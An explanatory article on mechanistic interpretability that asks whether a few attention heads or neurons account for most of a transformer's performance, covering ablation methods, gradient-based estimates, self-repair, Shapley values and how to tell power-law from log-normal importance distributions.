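# Heavy-tailed distributions of component importance in neural networks: do a few units do most of the work?

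## What does it mean to say that a few units do most of the work?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are tuned on data during training. The weights belong to many repeated parts. After training, researchers can switch off some of these parts with hardly any effect on the output, while switching off others does real damage. How uneven the parts are is an empirical question, and people make claims of quite different strength about it. Some say that a minority of parts accounts for most of the effect, others that a few parts are enormously more important than the rest, and others that importance follows a power law, the kind of distribution that also seems to fit the populations of cities. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

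### Inside a transformer language model

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's chat assistants. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a transformer language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.69 when $p$ is one half, 2.3 when $p$ is one tenth, and zero when $p$ is 1. Training lowers the average loss over a large amount of text, and researchers commonly use the same average to measure damage to a model.

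Between the text and the prediction, each token has a vector (a list of numbers) that travels upward through a stack of layers. Every layer holds an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after adding that layer's attention output. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared communication channel. They note that the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks below, leaving out a normalisation step to keep the algebra simple. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into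 scores for the next token.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors from that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors from the same positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream.

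The MLP processes each position separately. It contains many neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that vector to the stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and the MLP there combines them into a representation of that particular bridge.

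Some attention heads have a function simple enough to state in a sentence. The best-known example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied at length in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). When token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about the previous token into each position.

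### Attention sinks and nearly idle heads

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, even at positions where no token in the text is relevant to the head. In trained models, the weight at these positions tends to pile up on one uninformative token, usually the first in the text. This token is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives as one leading explanation that the sink lets a head leave the residual stream unchanged.

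A head that attends mostly to the sink is nearly idle because the sink's value vector is small; high attention alone would not make it idle. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that this vector is roughly 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that attention to such a token does close to nothing, because a weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the weighted average of their lengths. For example, if ordinary value vectors have length 1, the sink's has length 0.1, and a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, then the head's averaged value vector has length at most $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.145$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats one minus the sink's share of attention as a gate on the head. If the sink's value is near enough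 to zero to ignore, the head in this example outputs a twentieth of what it would have output with its attention spread over the other tokens alone.

A map of where a head attends is weak evidence of how much the head contributes. A head's activity can change from one token to the next. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a first-layer head in Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, that attends to the start-of-text marker by default and becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. A sink also doesn't always mean that a head is inactive. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found "broadcast" sinks, whose value vectors keep their normal size, in a small model trained to spread one piece of information to all positions.

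### Components, ablation and importance

A component, or unit, is any part of a network that a researcher can remove and score on its own. The units considered here are attention heads, MLP neurons and single weights, which differ greatly in size. In a network with a residual stream 768 numbers wide and heads 64 wide, one head has about 197,000 weights and one neuron about 1,500, so the number of weights in "a few units" depends on the type of unit.

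To ablate a component is to replace its output with zero, an average or some other value, and then run the network as before. The component's importance is the change in a stated measure of performance. With average loss as the measure,

$$I_i = L_{\text{without } i} - L_{\text{intact}}$$

If removing a certain head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.02, that head has an importance of 0.02. The score can be negative, since removing a component sometimes lowers the loss. Scoring every head this way takes one evaluation per head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) uses the example of BERT, an early Google language model, which requires 144 evaluations. There are so many neurons and weights that researchers often estimate the change in loss for each one instead of measuring it.

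### Concentrated, heavy-tailed, power law

Once every component has a score, one can ask how the scores are spread.

Importance is concentrated if a small share of the components accounts for a large share of the total. For example, it is concentrated if two of ten attention heads account for 80% of the summed importance, however the rest is divided among the other eight.

A distribution of scores has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) contrast heights, which have no heavy tail, with city sizes, which do. Adult American men are about 180 cm tall, and even the most extreme heights are within about a factor of two of that. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, but this average is not very informative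 because a significant part of the population lives in places several orders of magnitude larger.

In a power-law tail, the chance that a score exceeds $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail exponent, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. (Clauset and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the exponent of the density, which is larger by one.) Of the scores above any threshold in the tail, the same fraction also exceeds twice that threshold. If city sizes followed a power law with $\alpha = 1$, half of the cities above 100,000 people would also be above 200,000, and half of those above a million would be above two million. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve, is also heavy-tailed, but this fraction keeps shrinking as the threshold rises.

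Ten invented heads make the difference visible. Each column below ranks ten importance scores that add up to about 100.

| Rank | Two kinds of head | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 61.3 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 18.2 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
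| 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In every column the top two heads account for about 80% of the total, so all three columns are equally concentrated by that test. The column with two kinds of head has no heavy tail, because a thousand more heads of the same two kinds would never produce a score above 40. In the power-law column, each doubling of the rank divides the score by four (64.5, 16.1, 4.0, 1.0), which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.5. In the log-normal column, the same doublings divide the score by about 3.4, 3.7 and 8.

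The log-normal and power-law columns are hard to tell apart near the top, where people usually look. Ten scores are too few to tell which distribution they came from, and larger samples are often not enough either. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), which examines claimed power laws in network data, calls the two distributions very difficult to distinguish in finite samples. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) also allows for tails that are fatter than an exponential and thinner than a power law.

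An 80/20 split is particularly weak evidence of a power law, although people tend to associate the two. According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), a pure power law produces an exact 80/20 split only when its tail exponent is about 1.16. *Pareto's 80/20 Rule and the Gaussian Distribution* (2020) derives the rule from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is twice its mean. Nearly a third of the values in that distribution are negative, which would make no sense for wealth but is possible for ablation scores.

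A heavy-tailed distribution can also be less concentrated than one that is not heavy-tailed. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 3, the top fifth of components holds about 34% of the total importance, compared with about 52% under an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed.

### Important for what?

The shape of the distribution depends on how importance is measured. For example, removing one attention head might raise the loss by 2 on a rare kind of token and leave it unchanged on all others. If those tokens make up one in a thousand, the average loss rises by 0.002. Removing a second head might raise the loss by 0.01 on every token. The second head is then five times as important as the first when measured by average loss, but the first is 200 times as important as the second when measured only on the rare tokens.

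Olsson and colleagues make a similar distinction for in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Some researchers measure it by performance on specific tasks, which Olsson and colleagues call a micro perspective, and others by the general loss, a macro perspective. The choice of measure can determine whether importance appears concentrated. If ten equally common tasks each rely on a different head, importance is concentrated in one head for each task but spread evenly across the ten heads when averaged over all the tasks. Finding that a few heads account for performance on one task is therefore not evidence that a few heads account for the model's overall performance.

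### Breaking the network and doing its work

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. Barez and colleagues distinguish this from a stricter test of whether the component is sufficient, so that the behaviour occurs with only that component active. To test sufficiency, researchers run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, insert the component's activity from a run that had it, and check whether the behaviour appears.

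The two tests can give very different results. Suppose that a single neuron maintains the attention sink. Removing it would cause attention heads throughout the network that had been attending to the first token to add noise to the residual stream. The loss would rise sharply, and the neuron would get a very high score even though it contributed nothing directly to the predictions.

Redundancy produces the opposite error. Kadem and Zheng describe two components that implement the same function, so that removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one. If the loss is 3.0 intact, 3.0 without A, 3.0 without B and 3.5 without both, then A and B each score zero, even though removing them together raises the loss by 0.5. Kadem and Zheng conclude that a component's importance emerges from interactions and is not inherent to the component. A phrase such as "80% of total importance"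 therefore refers to a sum of separate scores, which need not equal the effect of removing all those components at once.

### Why the answer matters

Pruning deletes components from a trained model to make it smaller and faster. It mainly requires importance to be concentrated in a few components. If most heads score near zero, the shape of the tail hardly matters, but redundancy still does because pruning removes many components together.

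The extremes of the distribution matter more for other forms of compression, such as quantisation, which stores each of a model's numbers with fewer bits. The resulting rounding errors do more harm in some places than in others. Su and colleagues report that the small value vectors at attention sinks are especially sensitive to these errors, and that keeping the numbers for such tokens at full precision recovers much of the lost accuracy. An engineer who expects a heavy tail will look for the few places that need full precision before rounding the rest.

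People who want to explain a behaviour look for its circuit, a set of components that together carry it out. Barez and colleagues describe one line of this work as seeking the smallest set that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. If importance were strongly concentrated in a few components, these sets would be small enough for a person to study. But a heavy tail also makes the search riskier. If ten neurons out of 10,000 account for most of a behaviour, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

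## How is the importance of one component measured?

Ablation scores a component by the difference between the network's results with and without it. The layers above still need an input of the right size, so the researcher has to replace the component's output with something, and the score can change several-fold depending on the replacement. In large networks, exact scoring is also too slow for small units, and the faster estimates have errors of their own.

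### Choosing a replacement

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on an edited copy of the original input, for example one with different names. Resample ablation usually needs several evaluations per component, because a single random draw gives a noisy score.

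Zero ablation can give a high score to a component that carries almost no information. Imagine a neuron whose output lies between 9.9 and 10.1 on every input. Training has tuned the later layers to a constant of about 10, so setting the neuron to zero could do a lot of damage, while replacing its output with the mean would change very little. A few components with large, nearly constant outputs could therefore rank highest in a zero-ablation study. Mean ablation can insert a value that never occurs in normal operation. If a neuron outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half, for example, its mean is 5. Resampling inserts only values that do occur, but it may insert a 10 where the right value was 0, which gives the later layers false information.

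Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage here. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value itself, when it misleads the later layers or puts them in a state that never arose in training. To get as close as possible to deletion alone, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

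$$a_i^* = \arg\min_a \; L(\text{output of } i \text{ replaced by } a)$$

No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss than the best constant. A random replacement's loss is an average of the losses from many constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Finding the best constant takes a separate round of gradient descent for every component. Some spoofing may remain, since even the best constant can carry false information.

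Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task common to many of these studies. The model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". They scored the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 11.1% of the zero-ablation score, 33.0% of the mean-ablation score and 17.7% of the resample score. The order of the components also changed, so the scores did not all shrink by the same factor, which would have left the shape of the distribution unchanged. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

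Even the same method can disturb some components more than others. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. They express each replacement value as a dose, where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 2 removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2, well past its value on the false statement. If another neuron outputs 1 and −1, setting it to 0 gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation therefore disturbs the first neuron much more, even though the two neurons' outputs differ only by a constant.

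### Estimating the scores from a gradient

Ablating 144 heads one at a time takes little compute, but doing the same for neurons takes far more because there are so many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron outputs when Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, processes a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply the output of each head $h$ by a number $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact network and 0 when the head is ablated. The slope of the loss at $\xi_h = 1$ shows roughly how much the loss would change on the way down to 0. Their score is the average size of that slope over inputs $x$:

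$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output. One forward pass computes the loss and one backward pass computes the slopes for every head, so scoring a batch of text costs about as much as training on it. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) uses the same score on OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion weights.

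The absolute value in this formula affects the distribution of scores. Michel and colleagues found it crucial because, without it, positive and negative effects on different inputs cancel out. For example, a head that lowers the loss by 0.1 on half of the inputs and raises it by 0.1 on the rest has an average effect of zero, but it scores 0.1. The absolute value also prevents negative scores.

Michel and colleagues also rescale the scores so that the squares of the scores in each layer add up to 1. In a layer of 16 heads, the top head must then score between 0.25 and 1, so the top heads of any two such layers differ by at most a factor of four, even if their raw scores differ by a factor of a thousand. The rescaling may help with pruning, but it removes much of any heavy tail that would otherwise appear when scores are pooled across layers.

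The gradient describes a very small change, while ablation is a large one. Kramár and colleagues study a closely related estimate, attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the component's normal output and its replacement. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass. They found two common ways in which it misses important components:

- Softmax is nearly flat when one token already has almost all of the attention. If a head gives a token 99.9% of its attention and the replacement would reduce this to 0.1%, the gradient predicts a drop of only about 1.4 percentage points.
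- A component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. If they are +1.00 and −0.98, the total is 0.02. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 2% makes the total about 0.0004, which is 50 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues address the first problem by recomputing the softmax exactly, and the second by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They still recommend using the resulting estimates mainly as a filter, then actually ablating the components with the highest estimates. This is a sensible way to find the most important components, but the estimates for the rest remain unchecked.

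Gradient scores can also favour some layers over others. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) reports that pruning by a one-step gradient score removes heads mainly from the lower layers. The scores go out of date during pruning because, as *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) points out, removing any head changes the gradients of the rest.

Some estimates track ablation closely. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores components by how strongly they feed the attention heads or MLPs above them, and compares these scores with the damage from 156 ablations in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. Within layers, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Scores and damage both spanned four to five orders of magnitude. Components are clearly very unequal on this measure, but either a power law or a wide log-normal distribution could produce this range.

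### Direct effect on the output

The scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, before they become probabilities, are called logits. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the components, provided that one holds the final normalisation fixed. The direct effect of component $i$ on token $t$ is its term in that sum:

$$\mathrm{DE}_i(t) = \frac{w_t \cdot c_i}{\sigma}$$

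Here $c_i$ is the vector that the component adds to the stream, $w_t$ is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of $t$, and $\sigma$ is the normalisation factor. A single forward pass gives every component's direct effect, without ablation.

This method leaves out the effects a component has through other components. For example, the earlier head that an induction head relies on could have almost no direct effect on the output, even though induction fails without it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found that ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers' direct effects were close to zero. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives a link between a head's direct contribution to the correct token and the rise in loss when the head is ablated, but the derivation counts only the direct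 path.

A component can also have a large direct effect that a later component undoes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites). Where the opposed part is relevant to the output, the original contribution and its reversal both count as large direct effects, even though the network's prediction reflects only their net effect.

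### Activity is not importance

Some scores measure only how active a component is. For attention heads, a common choice is the gate described above, $g_h = 1 - \alpha_{h,\text{sink}}$, where $\alpha_{h,\text{sink}}$ is the sink's share of attention. Computing it takes one forward pass and requires no gradient or correct answer. However, it doesn't measure the head's effect on performance. A head that attends mostly to ordinary tokens scores high even if no later layer uses the vectors it writes, or if another head also supplies them.

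A component with a low activity score can still be important. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identified the components that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, relies on for six tasks. Only three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six. One of them, head 10 in layer 4, behaves as an attention sink, and its activity score at the end of the prompt would class it as idle.

Because $g_h$ lies between 0 and 1, its distribution cannot have a heavy tail. At most, it can show that a minority of heads accounts for most of the activity.

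### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested in most layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. This is surprising because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that use it. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they measured the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP on the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output from 15 other prompts and measured the direct effects of the later layers again.

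When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they call the Hydra effect. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The linear fit between direct effect and compensation was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

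A single-ablation score for one of these middle layers therefore reflects only about 30% of the layer's direct contribution. Earlier researchers suggested that models learn to compensate in this way from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

These results came from removing whole layers on one kind of prompt, whereas Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text. In their main experiment, they ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn by resampling, using a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training dataset. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit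 by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads, especially in later layers, and saw the same pattern in other model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with substantial direct effects, they found no clear relation between the head's direct effect on a token and the result of ablating the head there.

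Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller factor and become larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. How often the factor shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the factor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

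The last MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the single most helpful one made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The most helpful neuron was not always the same one. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda describe component importance as "extremely heavy-tailed" and say that even a large fractional error would therefore not change which components matter. They do not fit a distribution to support this, and their claim is about identifying the top components, not about the shape of the tail. A power-law tail would keep its exponent if self-repair multiplied every score by 0.3, or by a random factor unrelated to size. The exponent would change if repair were stronger for more important components, which McGrath and colleagues think likely. For example, if the measured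 score grew only as the square root of the true one, a tail exponent of 1 would become 2, and the tail would look much lighter than it is.

### Backups and counterweights

Researchers have since studied in more detail what compensates for a missing component. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads are directly responsible for much of the model's ability to produce the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally prefers the right name to the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual scores.

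Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for one component at a time in the intact model is guaranteed to find such backups. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and a useless component have the same activity, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero, and differ only once the main component is removed. Their own method therefore ablates each candidate twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94 under their method and 0.60 under ordinary single ablation, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Their method requires a researcher to know the main heads first.

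Some of what looks like backup may be reduced suppression. GPT-2 Small also has heads that lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, and they do this less when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the name task to two such heads and finds that the backup heads work differently.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that compensation in general is always active, opposing the main components even when they are intact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they found one or two neurons that accounted for over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true, and changed the output of these neurons by measured amounts. Most later components responded in close to a straight line, including at amounts not used to fit the line, whereas dormant backups would be expected to do nothing until the signal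 had fallen far enough and then switch on. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them in the direction that opposes the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, which came from a different task and was measured against a head's direct effect. On the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the straight-line rule, so the rule may not cover every backup.

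The distinction determines which score is misleading. Suppose that component P raises the correct logit by 1 and component N responds to P by lowering it by 0.7. Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3, which is P's net contribution, so the direct effect of 1 overstates P's importance. With a true backup, the ablation score understates importance, because it is near zero even though the model depends on the function.

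Self-repair also varies between models, so ablation scores from different models may not be comparable. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the right name until the lost direct contribution reached 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the model did slightly better than before. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the loss remained. Ablation therefore makes a direct contribution of the same size look far more important in Pythia-12B than in Pythia-410M.

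### Sharing out the credit

Suppose a model has three attention heads, A, B and C. Either A or B is enough for some task, so the loss rises by 1 only if both are removed. Removing C always raises the loss by 0.2. Ablating one head at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.2, so C seems to be the only head that matters, although removing all three would raise the loss by 1.2.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide that 1.2 among the heads. It is a component's average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other components. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, define it for a network with a set $N$ of $n$ components as

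$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $V(S)$ is the performance of the network with only the components in $S$ working. An equivalent procedure is to start with every component switched off, switch them on in random order, and record how much each one adds. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. C always adds 0.2.

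| Method | A | B | C | Share of the top head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Ablation after A has gone | n/a | 1 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 42% |

Every row describes the same network. A gradient score would probably give the same result as single ablation, because turning A down slightly makes no difference while B is working.

The choice of measure can change a whole distribution just as much. In a hypothetical model, four separate groups of one, two, four and eight interchangeable heads each perform a different, equally valuable function. Single ablation gives the head that works alone a score of 1 and the other fourteen a score of 0, so that head holds the entire total. Its Shapley value is also 1, but each head in the groups of two, four and eight gets 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 respectively, so the top head holds a quarter of the total.

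Ghorbani and Zou favour the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide the total among components that meets three conditions: a component that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable components get equal scores, and a component's score for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its scores for each. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) prove that neither attention weights nor leave-one-out scores can be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case.

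A model with 144 heads has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of heads, which is too many to test, so researchers sample random orders of the heads instead. Ghorbani and Zou worked with image-recognition networks, whose filters play much the same role as neurons. They saved time by skipping subsets so small that the network no longer worked, and by sampling mostly filters near the cutoff for the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, this reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. In a larger network, removing the ten highest-scoring of 17,216 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%.

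*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies the same idea to attention heads, switching each head on or off and measuring performance relative to a model with all heads off. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) notes that this method, unlike gradients, doesn't need a differentiable measure of performance. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores the 704 heads of TinyLlama with an approximation that considers only pairs of heads. This can miss the importance of larger groups. If three heads are interchangeable, removing any two of them doesn't reduce performance, even if removing all three would.

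Shapley values give every subset size equal weight, so about half of the average comes from networks missing more than half of their components. These networks are very different from the one in use, and better sampling would not fix this problem. Shapley values also don't always predict the effect of deleting a component. Head A has a Shapley value of 0.5, but deleting it has no effect.

A compromise that takes less computation is to test components while many others are off. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that ablating single heads made no significant difference for most samples. Its method ablates 75% of the heads at a time. With more than half the heads ablated at a time, the resulting scores could be used to reproduce the model's behaviour with fewer heads.

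### Negative scores

Removing a component can also improve performance on the chosen measure. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of a translation model, and only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount. Four of those eight improved it. At their significance threshold of 1%, about one of the 96 removals would appear significant by chance.

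Negative scores make shares of the total hard to interpret. In the example of P and N, the direct effects are 1 and −0.7, so P's share of the 0.3 total is 333%. The single-ablation scores are 0.3 and −0.7, which add up to −0.4 rather than 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.65 and −0.35, which add up to 0.3, but one is still negative.

A power law describes only positive numbers, so a researcher has to discard the negative scores, analyse them separately or take absolute values. Taking absolute values treats a harmful head as equal to one that helps by the same amount. It also turns measurement noise around zero into many small positive scores, so a power law fitted to them partly fits the noise. The result also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after taking absolute values. Kramár and colleagues average first when they define a component's true contribution, but take absolute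 values first when they estimate it, so that opposite effects on different prompts are less likely to cancel and hide an important component.

### The choice of metric and data

The choice of performance measure can create or remove a heavy tail by itself. Suppose removing one component lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.99 to 0.90, and removing another lowers it from 0.02 to 0.001. The first effect is almost five times as large as the second when measured by probability (0.09 against 0.019), but the second is about 30 times as large as the first when measured by loss (3.0 against 0.095). Changes in probability or accuracy can never exceed 1, so their distribution has no heavy tail, while changes in loss have no upper limit.

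Perplexity, another common measure, is $e$ to the power of the average loss, and it stretches the upper end further. Let $X$ be the rise in loss from ablating a component, and suppose that $X$ follows an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. Perplexity then grows by a factor of $e^X$, and

$$P(e^X > y) = P(X > \ln y) = e^{-\lambda \ln y} = y^{-\lambda}$$

which is a power law with tail exponent $\lambda$. For small effects the two measures are nearly proportional, but the largest effects are the ones that determine the tail.

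Researchers also differ on whether to compare the ablated model's predictions with the correct answers or with the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson use the intact model's predictions because they want to explain what the model does, right or wrong. If the measure is zero only when the predictions are identical, any change counts as damage and no score is negative. A head that causes mistakes would therefore score as important, although a comparison with the correct answers would score it as harmful.

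Importance scores carry over only partly from one dataset to another. When Michel and colleagues repeated their ablations on text from a different domain, heads' effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. Scores for a narrow task can be very uneven. *HydraHead* (2026) scored the heads of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on retrieving information from long texts. Within each layer of 16 heads, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all scores are equal, averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.92. The maximum for 16 heads is 0.94, so in at least one layer a single head had nearly all of the importance for retrieval.

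## How can a power law be told from a merely uneven distribution?

One layer of Qwen3-1.7B has a Gini coefficient of 0.92, which means importance there is highly concentrated. This gives very little information about the tail, because a Gini coefficient summarises all of the scores, while a power law describes only how quickly the largest ones become rarer. To argue for a power law, a researcher has to fit one to the largest scores, check that the fit is plausible, and show that other distributions fit worse.

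### The candidate distributions

Three distributions matter most here:

| Distribution | Density at $x$ | Chance of exceeding $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$ | $e^{-\lambda x}$ |
| Log-normal | $\frac{1}{x\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(\ln x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$ | $1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$ |
| Pareto, for $x \ge x_{\min}$ | $\alpha\, x_{\min}^{\alpha}\, x^{-(\alpha+1)}$ | $(x/x_{\min})^{-\alpha}$ |

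The density at $x$ measures how common scores near $x$ are, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A Pareto distribution is a power law that holds for scores of at least $x_{\min}$. Its density is proportional to $x^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and $\alpha+1$ is called the density exponent.

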